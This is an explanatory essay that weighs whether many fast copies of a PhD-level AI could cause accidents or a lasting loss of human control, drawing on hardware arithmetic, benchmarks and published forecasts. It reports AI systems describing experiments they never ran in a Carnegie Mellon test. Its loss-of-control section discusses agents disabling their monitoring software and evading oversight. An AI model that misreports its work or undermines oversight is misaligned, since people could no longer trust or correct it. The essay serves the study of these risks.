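# How speed and copying could make a PhD-level AI dangerous

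## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from speed and copying holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could be dangerous without being cleverer than the people around it. Much of the worry about AI starts instead from a machine that can out-think everybody. In this argument, the system has only the ability of an average PhD student, but it works many times faster than a student and runs in thousands or millions of copies. Together the copies could do an enormous amount of work in a short time. Some of it could be work that nobody wanted, and people might find out too late to stop it.

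The AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and then produce text of their own. They read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's weights store what it has learned. *ИИ для ученых* (2026), from the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, defines weights as the numerical parameters that result from training. The weights are kept in a file, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and copying the file copies the model with all its skills and faults. Each running session is called a copy, or instance, and many copies can run the same weights at once. An agent is a model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The argument is about agents, because a chatbot that answers a question and stops can do harm only through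 the person who reads the answer.

Written out, the argument has six premises:

1. One copy of the system has about the ability of an average PhD student.
2. That copy works much faster than a person.
3. Copying the system costs little, so a great many copies can run at once.
4. Speed and copies combine into an effective capability far above that of a single copy at human speed.
5. Some of the system's actions will be unintended: neither its developers nor its users wanted them.
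6. People cannot notice those actions and stop them in time.

Arithmetic is enough to settle a good deal about speed and the cost of copying, but much less about premise 4. A thousand mediocre apple pickers can clear an orchard, but a thousand mediocre chess players don't add up to a grandmaster, and each job has to be examined to see which case it resembles. Premise 5 doesn't depend on speed, since a single slow agent can also do what nobody asked for. Speed and number matter again for premise 6, because supervision that works for one agent at human pace may be hopeless for a million agents at a hundred times that pace.

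### Accident and loss of control

People draw two conclusions from these premises, often together. One is that such a system could cause a serious accident that damages computer networks, loses money or harms people, after which people would stop it and recover. The other is that it could take lasting control, which would prevent people from recovering.

The six premises nearly establish that an accident is possible, lacking only the premise that the agents have access to something that would cause serious harm if they broke it. Lasting control would require more. The copies would have to keep running after people noticed them and tried to switch them off. They would have to work toward the same goal for months, which is different from a million separate tasks going wrong. They would also have to defeat defenders who have many fast AI systems of their own, and control enough of what people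 depend on (electricity, chips, money) that taking it back would be ruinous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued that enough AIs of merely human ability could do all this, but that doesn't follow from the six premises alone.

The stricter of the current definitions reflects this gap. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and getting control back is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, they say, the systems must have capabilities that could undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy them somewhere that gives them the opportunity. Their list of capabilities, which they don't present as complete, includes deception, persuasion, evading oversight, and "situational awareness",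 which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. The list doesn't include speed, and it covers number only through a system's ability to copy itself. So a system could satisfy premises 1 to 4 and still lack several of the things that Bengio and colleagues think a takeover requires. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control, though agents have improved a good deal since then.

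Other definitions set the bar lower. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets no minimum duration, so an agent that ignored its operators for one afternoon would count. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, go further and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, people can lose control by degrees, and can lose it to AI far below superintelligence. The AI need not gain any control, because disruption is enough. This is a sensible way to think about what matters to people, but it covers both a day's outage and a permanent takeover, and most of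 the dispute here is about the difference between the two. In what follows, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems, and it is lasting when it also meets Bengio and colleagues' condition about regaining control.

Loss of control can also be active or passive. It is active when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them. It is passive when people stop exercising control because they rely on the systems for decisions and no longer oversee them meaningfully. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter to the active kind, but having many fast systems is relevant to both. If a million agents produce more work than anyone can read, people may stop reading it, even if no agent tried to make that happen.

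### Where the idea comes from

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) separated speed from cleverness. He called a mind of human quality that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity", and a mind that is more than a sped-up human one "strong superhumanity". He thought a fast mind could talk its way out of confinement, but he doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight however fast it ran. He expected that we could learn more about the future by thinking about strong superhumanity.

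In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) discusses two kinds of explosion. In an "intelligence explosion", which the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965, machines design more intelligent machines. In a "speed explosion", machines of human-level intelligence design faster chips and so become faster designers. If speed doubles after every two years of the designers' subjective time, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the whole series adds up to four years. A footnote adds a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, an idea Chalmers credits to Ray Solomonoff. Chalmers treats the explosions of speed and intelligence as logically independent, and he assumes throughout that more speed alone does not count as more intelligence. The argument from speed and copying doesn't need any of these explosions, because it works with a fixed speed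 and a fixed population, even if the machines never improve.

The terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation, and it does best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, roughly as humans are compared with other animals. A million fast PhD-level copies would have speed and numbers but not superior quality of thought. Whether they would amount to a collective superintelligence depends on how well they work together. Bostrom also held that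 each form could eventually produce the others, so the copies might later build a quality superintelligence.

His example of pure speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to reproduce what a brain does. In the passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times the speed of a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it fits a millennium of intellectual work into one working day. The thesis claim is plausible, since five hours at 10,000 times the speed is equivalent to 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without sleep. The factor of 10,000 is only an illustration, because nobody has built such an emulation and language models are not emulations.

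A new copy of a machine mind starts with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas a new human starts with nothing and needs a quarter of a century to reach a doctorate. Bostrom (2009) had already made this point in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the boldest claim of the four in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023). His first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence in machines is possible, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer with human-level *learning* ability would generally surpass human intelligence because of advantages computers already have. It could copy itself onto every computer it had access to and pool the experience of all the copies. It could also read the whole internet, while a human brain takes in information through narrow channels. If he is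 right, premise 4 nearly follows, since many human-level learners working this way would soon be much better than human-level.

The argument depends heavily on what "learning" means. Bengio's evidence that pooling works comes from federated learning and distributed training, which spread the training of one network over many machines. Copies deployed after training share the same weights, but what one copy learns on the job does not reach the others unless somebody trains the model again or the copies exchange notes. Bengio also grants that evolution gave brains useful built-in tendencies that AI systems lack. A system can therefore match a PhD student's present skill without matching the student's ability to improve over four years, and Bengio's hypothesis covers only systems that match both.

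### Human-equivalent work

A simple formula puts speed and number on one scale:

W = N × s × t

Here N is the number of copies, s is the speed-up factor (how many times faster than a person each copy thinks), and t is the running time in years. W is human-equivalent work, in years of one person's work. A thousand copies running at ten times human speed for a month do 1,000 × 10 × 1/12, or about 833 years' worth. This counts a year of nonstop running at human speed as a year of work. A person works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so counting in working years multiplies the result by a little over four.

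W measures how much work a system does, not what it is capable of doing. A thousand copies at human speed for a year and a single copy at a thousand times human speed for a year both give W = 1,000, but they are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people looking in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one would. The formula also has no term for quality. If a problem is beyond the system, it may still be unsolved after 833 years of work, and W is the same whether or not the system solves it.

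### What "PhD-level" can mean

The phrase "as capable as an average PhD student" can refer to a student's knowledge, research skill, or ability to keep a project on course for weeks. Late-2026 models are at quite different levels on these three measures.

The best AI models are well past the average student in exam knowledge. The usual test is GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, GPT-4 scored 39% on it, compared with around 70% for human experts, and GPT-5.2 reached 92% in December 2025. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that Stanford's AI Index uses a higher expert baseline of 81.2%, which the best models also beat. They do so in all three sciences, which no one expects of a student.

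Research is different, and the biologist Claus Wilke objected to the label "PhD-level" for this reason. FlowingData's *phd level intelligence is a misnomer of ai marketing* (2025) quotes him arguing that a PhD requires tenacity, self-reflection, and the ability to cope with facts that few people have encountered before, but not exceptional intelligence. He thought AI presumably had the tenacity but lacked the other two.

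Since then, how well Wilke's complaint holds up has come to depend on the field. It holds up poorly in mathematics. Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist, spent several weeks on a problem about splitting a special graph into cycles. A friend then gave it to Claude Opus 4.6, which found a construction in about an hour, on its 31st attempt, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука. Knuth supplied the proof that it works for all odd sizes. Several newer models have followed Opus 4.6. In The Conversation's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, a computer-security researcher estimated that six weeks with AI tools gave him what would have taken a supervised PhD student at least a year. He developed the ideas in conversation with the model and checked its output himself, so his estimate applies to AI working as a very good assistant under supervision.

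Without a supervisor, results in the natural sciences are much worse. Inc. Russia describes a late-2026 test at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tackled 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, with powerful computers and no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the original researchers. About 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the systems described work they had not done. These results call for some caution because GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time. An average PhD student might also fail on open problems, though students do not usually invent their experiments. Extra hours did not help either. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly despite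 a large W, averaging 19.5 hours per problem, while GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine, had a median of 1.3 hours.

The common measure of reliability over weeks is the "time horizon" devised by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that this is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 50% probability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though METR's margin of error for the latter ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026 the record was about 16 hours, for Claude Mythos. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the tasks are all software, and that real engineers maintain projects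 for months or years.

The low bar matters because an agent that gets each sixteen-hour stretch (two working days) right half the time will get through ten in a row, a month's work, about once in a thousand tries. This estimate is rough because agents catch some of their own mistakes. The trend is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

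In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Gains were fast wherever a computer can check the answer and weaker where the task calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR also found that human researchers at Anthropic still ran the work in autumn 2026 and used AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon grow (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

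A single model can show the same unevenness. Noam Brown of OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi agrees that it solves extremely hard problems but complains that it has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

Premise 1 is therefore a modest starting point. It understates the best models' ability in mathematics and exam-like tasks, but overstates how honestly they check their own work and how well they handle long projects without supervision. Those weaknesses count more against the conclusion about a bid for control than the one about accidents, because an agent that loses track of a project after a few days would probably struggle to pursue control patiently but could well cause an accident.

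## How fast a model can run and in how many copies

Premise 2 is that one copy works much faster than a person, and premise 3 is that a great many copies can run at once. Both depend on the same hardware, and chips used to speed up one copy are not free to run another. The highest figures for speed and number of copies therefore never apply at the same time.

### What sets the speed of one copy

A language model writes one token at a time. It chooses each token with a calculation called a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the model's layers in order. It then adds the token to the text and starts again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a second chip can't start on the second half of an answer before the first half is written.

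During each pass the chip has to fetch the weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's A100, a standard AI chip from 2020, reads about 2,000 gigabytes a second. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or 175 gigabytes at one byte each. At that rate the hardware can read all the weights about 12 times a second, producing one token each time. A chip that did arithmetic ten times faster but read memory at the same speed would hardly produce tokens any faster.

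A model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for everything it has read, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. On each pass, it reads this cache as well as its weights. As the text gets longer, the bottleneck moves from reading the weights to reading the cache, as kenhuangus explains in *Agentic AI*. An agent therefore tends to slow down over a long task.

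Operators can make a copy faster by spreading its weights over many chips, so that each chip reads only its own slice. But the chips have to exchange partial results at every layer, and beyond some point they spend most of their time waiting for each other's results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example in a 2023 forecast of what AI would look like in 2030. GPT-3's main operation multiplies by a table of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers. An A100 chip can work efficiently on blocks as small as 1,024 by 1,024, so operators could split the table across 576 chips, 72 times as many as in an ordinary eight-chip machine. Steinhardt guessed that communication would reduce the speedup from 72 times to about 30.

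Hardware makers used to compete mainly on throughput, the total number of tokens a system produces for all its users. TrendForce (2026) describes a shift towards low latency (short delays), because an agent can't take its next step until the last one finishes. In August 2026 OpenAI published results for Jalapeño, its own chip for inference (running a trained model). Jalapeño finished a fixed request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens between 1.7 and 3.6 times as fast as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. The test used single requests, which place less demand on memory than long agent sessions do.

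The highest speeds come from smaller models on unusual chips. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model that runs on dinner-plate-sized chips from Cerebras. OpenAI said it generates more than 1,000 tokens a second.

### Multiples of human speed

To turn tokens per second into a speed-up factor, one needs a figure for human thought. Steinhardt used 380 words a minute, an estimate from a psychological study of inner speech. That is close to the speeds at which people read (about 300) and can follow speeded-up speech (about 400). At three quarters of a word per token it comes to roughly 500 tokens a minute, or 8.3 a second, so

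s ≈ tokens per second ÷ 8.3

When Steinhardt and a colleague timed OpenAI's models in April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly human speed. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 1,641, about three times human speed. A model writing 100 tokens a second runs at about 12 times human speed, and Codex-Spark, at 1,000 tokens a second, runs at about 120 times.

These multiples are crude, partly because the human figure could be ten times higher. The 380 words a minute count inner speech as people experience it, in fragments. The same study found that the thoughts come to about 4,200 words a minute when written out as full sentences, and by that measure Codex-Spark runs at 11 times human speed. The *Compute Forecast* for the scenario AI 2027 also uses a different baseline, counting 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed, whereas Steinhardt's figure would make it 79 times.

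A model's words can also accomplish more or less than the same number of words of human thought. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning about something a person sees at a glance. But some of its output is finished code or an argument with references, which nobody produces at 380 words a minute.

And s applies only while the model is generating text. An agent that runs a test, loads a web page or orders a chemical has to wait for the result as a person would, and by Amdahl's law those waits limit the speed-up of the whole task. Ordinary chat products spend even more time waiting, mostly for their users' next command, according to 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026).

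A better measure compares the time a person and a model need to do the same work equally well. By this measure, the speedup s can be very large. Claude Opus 4.6 spent an hour on Knuth's problem, while Knuth spent several weeks. But people report such cases because they are striking. A reasonable estimate is that current models think between a few times and about a hundred times as fast as people, and the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

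### Why training leaves room for many copies

A chip can use each set of weights it fetches for many sessions before fetching the next set. Each additional copy on a machine therefore takes far fewer resources than the first, until the copies' caches fill the memory.

Developers also own or rent far more hardware than one copy needs, because training requires it. During training, a model processes a huge body of text, and each token takes about three times as much arithmetic as it does in use. When training ends, the chips are still available to run copies of the model. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and one forward pass, which produces one token, takes 3.5 × 10¹¹. The same amount of computing could therefore run about 9 × 10¹¹ passes. At 500 tokens a minute, that is about 3,400 years of thinking at human speed, so the developer could have run 3,400 copies for a year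 with the computing it used for training.

This sum probably overestimates the number of copies, since it counts only arithmetic. Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy by processing whole texts in parallel, but during generation those units sit idle while data is fetched from memory. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and progress, rates chips for agent work using a simulated agent that has 262,000 tokens of text in its cache and processes about 1,000 more with each request. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 does eight times the work of the older H200 on this index, a far bigger advantage than it has in raw arithmetic, which shows how much memory matters. When Epoch checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

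### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

Steinhardt applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical model he called GPT2030. He expected its training run to take about 10²⁸ operations, some 33,000 times as many as GPT-3's. Developers get the best results by splitting such growth evenly between a larger model and more data. A larger model takes more compute to run, so only the growth in data, a factor of about 180 (the square root of 33,000), increases the number of copies. He multiplied this by another four because GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it learned from. The result is about 2.5 million years of human-speed work.

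He then allowed for developers running short of text, which reduced his central factor from 180 to 100, and settled on 1.8 million years. Multiplying his factors (3,400 × 4 × 100) gives about 1.4 million, but the difference is small compared with his range of 0.4 to 10 million. Karnofsky gets hundreds of millions of copies by assuming a training run a hundred times larger.

Steinhardt's median forecast was that GPT2030 would run at five times human speed, with a range from half to 20 times. He thought developers would have little practical reason to make it faster. He wrote that GPT2030's copies, running at five times human speed, could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months.

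That last step goes wrong. A training budget is an amount of computing, and how quickly a developer can spend it depends on how much hardware there is. Elsewhere in the forecast Steinhardt assumes that training takes up to 1.2 years, and concludes that the developer has enough chips for 1.5 million copies at human speed. Those chips need

1.8 million ÷ 1.5 million = 1.2 years

to do the work, which is simply the length of the training run again. They could instead run 300,000 copies at five times human speed, but the total output would be the same. In 2.4 months they would do 300,000 years of work. To finish 1.8 million years in that time, the developer would need 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, which takes six times as much hardware.

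The claim still holds if a company adds that much hardware after training or trains the model in 2.4 months to begin with. But the figure of 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months doesn't follow from Steinhardt's hardware estimate.

### Trading number for speed

Operators can use a given stock of chips to run many copies of a model or fewer, faster ones. Under Steinhardt's rule, they can replace k³ copies with one that runs k² times faster. Total output falls by a factor of k because the chips use some of their capacity to communicate with each other.

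With k = 5, the hardware for 125 copies can instead run a single copy 25 times as fast. If the 125 copies each ran at five times human speed, the single copy runs at 125 times human speed. Each unit of work takes five times as much hardware time, which can be worthwhile when the work is urgent.

Steinhardt also misapplies this rule. He starts with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and says that a fifth as many, 360,000, could run at 125 times. Each would do a year's work in about three days. But it is the output that falls to a fifth. The number of copies falls by k³, or 125:

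1.8 million ÷ 125 = 14,400 copies

In three days the hardware therefore does 14,400 agent-years of work, so his figure is 25 times too high. The smaller stock of chips that his training estimate supports would do 2,400 agent-years in the same time. That is still far more work than any supervisor could read, but it is closer to a large laboratory's annual output than to a country's.

The rule is also optimistic for some hardware. Steinhardt thought it held in theory for speed-ups of at least 100 times, but noted that chip makers had been improving arithmetic faster than communication, which reduces how far a model can be efficiently split across chips. He calculated that a single copy's top speed, with the model split across as many chips as is efficient, was about twelve times lower on Nvidia's H100 than on the larger version of the older A100. Chips designed for low latency may have reversed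 that trend.

A count of copies is therefore incomplete without the speed at which each copy runs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes both in its hardware benchmark, which replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run per megawatt while each one meets a target output speed.

### Amodei's country of geniuses and other counts

The best-known description of a large population of fast AI copies comes from Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI". Under that definition, the hardware that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, which matches the size he projected for computing clusters by about 2027. Each copy takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or the physical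 world may limit it. The copies can work separately or together, and Amodei calls them collectively a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei's argument relies on a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, whereas premise 1 assumes only one as capable as an average PhD student. His conclusions about what a country of geniuses could do therefore don't automatically apply here. His figures for the speed and number of copies do apply, because the calculation doesn't depend on how clever the copies are.

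These estimates leave a wide range. By Steinhardt's measure, 10 to 100 times human speed is 83 to 830 tokens a second. A small model on specialized chips already runs faster than that, but one can't assume both the top speed and the full number of copies. By Steinhardt's rule, a cluster that runs a million copies at 10 times human speed could run only about 32,000 at 100 times. Amodei is also imprecise about speed in a thought experiment about national security. He imagines a country of 50 million people, says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, and concludes that the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. Ten is the more careful number because it allows for time spent waiting.

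More recent estimates start from hardware that companies have bought or are about to buy. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimate in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI alone could deploy tens of millions of "digital workers" on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. They describe the calculation as speculative.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents could run at once worldwide. AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor, and its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. Li and Bye projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-class chips they would support, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes the result as 33 to 171 million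 simultaneous agents using frontier models. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

Because agents can run day and night, Li and Bye count the frontier agents as equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison counts only hours, not the agents' speed, which would raise the figure, or the quality of their work, which would lower it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when Epoch tried six models, including the two best, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met the standard it sets for employees.

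No single developer has all those chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, an average of at most a tenth each. A developer with a tenth of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run 3 to 17 million frontier agents if it stopped training models and serving customers.

| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | Speed-up | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
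| Steinhardt, corrected | One developer, 2030 | 1.5 million | 1 | 1.5 million |
| Amodei | One training cluster, about 2027 | Each million | 10–100 | 10–100 million |
| AI 2027 | 6% of a leading company's computing, end of 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI, 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | Tens of millions |
| Li and Bye | All AI memory shipped 2025–27 | 33–171 million | Not counted | 33–171 million |

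The estimates count different things, and the one from AI 2027 assumes large but uncertain gains in efficiency. Even so, Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 now looks too low on the number of copies and about right or too low on speed, with more than three years left. He also guessed that GPT2030 would work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. METR's May 2026 record of 16 hours, or two working days, isn't far short of that, though only at a 50% success rate. Premise 3's "thousands or millions" therefore describes what a leading laboratory can already do or soon will, if it chooses to use its chips that way.

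### Falling costs

For anyone outside a laboratory, the number of copies they can run depends on price. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA's hardest questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents per question.

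That 725-fold drop is much larger than the average rate would give over the same period, which is about 47-fold. The fall is fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 66% a quarter and slowing to 32% after two years, which is still nearly fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower rate, between five- and tenfold a year.

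These rates apply directly to the argument because premise 1 fixes the level of ability. Whatever benchmark score represents an average PhD student, a budget that pays for 1,000 copies at that level this year pays for about 13,000 next year at Roodman and Bye's average rate. Developers still don't spend less, because they keep moving to better and more expensive models. Rates based on benchmark scores also somewhat overstate the growth in copies, because answering an exam question has become cheaper faster than finishing a long project, which involves failed attempts, checking and supervision.

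*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the "AI population" at a fixed level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, because efficiency improves about tenfold a year and the computing available for inference grows 2.5-fold. This estimate counts some progress twice, since the tenfold figure is based partly on prices, which also fall as chips improve. Even at ten- or fifteenfold a year, a thousand copies would become a hundred thousand or more within two years.

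### Which limits bind: chips, power and price

Memory is currently the tightest constraint. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of both the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, according to Epoch AI. Agents make the shortage worse because they repeatedly reread the same text. More than 85% of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached text, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing cached text takes little computation, but the cache takes up memory, and operators serving long sessions must move some of it to slower storage, according to SemiAnalysis. The memory maker Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

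Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agents grew faster than raw computing in the year to mid-2026, 4.6-fold against 2.6-fold. Epoch expects growth in agent capacity to slow, because the newest Nvidia generation improved performance on agent work eightfold over the H200 and the next should improve it only about 2.2-fold.

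The largest AI data centres now need nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and experts disagree on how soon power will limit AI computing. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, the chip analyst Dylan Patel lists power as a bottleneck alongside memory and logic chips, but argues that it won't hold back the United States. His interviewer puts the rent for a gigawatt of AI computing at $10–13 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, enough to rent three or four gigawatts for the quarter at that price.

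High prices keep everyone else from running frontier agents by the million. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the hardware in their estimate ran agents for customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Dividing that by the estimated number of agents gives between $80,000 and $800,000 per agent per year, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. A million frontier agents would cost at least $80 billion a year, which almost nobody could pay, but many companies could afford a thousand. So for the next year or two, only developers and the largest cloud companies are likely to run frontier copies by the million. More organizations could run large numbers of cheaper models, and falling costs are making each level of ability affordable to more people.

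### What copies can learn from each other

If a million copies of a model each have a day's experience, they have a million days between them, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500 years of learning a day. He got the argument from Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a change that helps one copy can be applied directly to all the others, whereas two people can't merge what they have learned because their brains are wired differently.

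In training, each copy of the model handles its own batch of examples and calculates a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change to improve the result. A central program averages the gradients, adjusts the weights and sends the new ones to every copy. Doubling the number of examples per step is at first nearly as good as doubling the number of training steps. Past a "critical batch size", the extra examples mostly repeat what the others have contributed. Steinhardt points out that developers routinely use batches in the millions, so a million copies would not be too many for this method.

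But the 2,500 years measure experience, which doesn't automatically become skill. Someone or something has to judge which attempts went well. This is easy when the attempt is a computer program that can be tested, and hard when it is advice whose results appear months later. Models also tend to need many more examples than people do. Copies already at work don't gain skill this way until the developer trains the model again.

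Copies can share some information without training. An agent can write its findings to a file that others can read immediately. But every reader has to use tokens to read the file and hold it in memory, so a million agents can't each read a million reports a day, and some of them have to select and summarise for the rest. Operators can also duplicate a running session by copying its key-value cache. If one agent has spent an hour reading a company's software, a thousand new sessions can start with everything it worked out, including its mistakes, without repeating the hour.

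## What extra speed and extra copies achieve

Premise 4 is that speed and number of copies combine into a capability far above that of one copy at human speed. The formula for human-equivalent work can't show whether this is true, because it weights speed and number equally. For many problems only one of the two helps, and for some neither does.

### Steps that must follow one another

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that time matters because it lets events happen one after another, which he calls "serial causal depth". A medieval king who hired ten times as many scholars would not have got transistors ten times sooner, because nobody could invent the transistor until somebody else had discovered electricity and told them about it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Intel, which could have doubled its research staff to try to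 bring out new chips twice as fast, but didn't. He infers that the company expects its most valuable discoveries to depend on others that it hasn't made yet.

When each step of a task depends on the one before, one fast copy achieves more than many slow ones. If the steps require only thinking, a copy running at 100 times human speed can finish in a year what would take a person a century, whereas with a hundred copies at human speed, most would spend that year waiting for another copy's result.

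Faster thinking speeds up research only where thinking is the bottleneck, which excludes a lot of science. In theoretical mathematics, according to Yudkowsky, progress depends on how fast researchers think. High-energy physicists wait for accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He suggests testing other fields by whether the laboratory closes at night. Observatories schedule every minute of telescope time because telescopes are scarce. Most laboratories close so that people can sleep, which suggests that people are the scarce resource there.

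The test is good, but it supports only a modest speed-up. A laboratory open for eight hours a day leaves its instruments idle for the other sixteen. If the researchers became three times as fast and stopped sleeping, the instruments could run around the clock, and any further speed would only mean more time spent waiting for them.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law turns this into arithmetic. Let f be the share of a task's time that goes into thinking, and s the factor by which the thinking speeds up. The whole task then speeds up by

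1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes 90% of the time on a task and becomes 1,000 times faster, the whole task goes about 10 times faster. If thinking takes 99% of the time, the task goes about 91 times faster. However fast thinking becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of the original time spent thinking. That limit is 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

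| Share of the task that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

For a task that is 90% thinking, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed gains almost nothing. Current models think between a few times and about a hundred times as fast as people, so they are already near the maximum speedup for much ordinary work. Extremely high speeds matter only for tasks with hardly any waiting.

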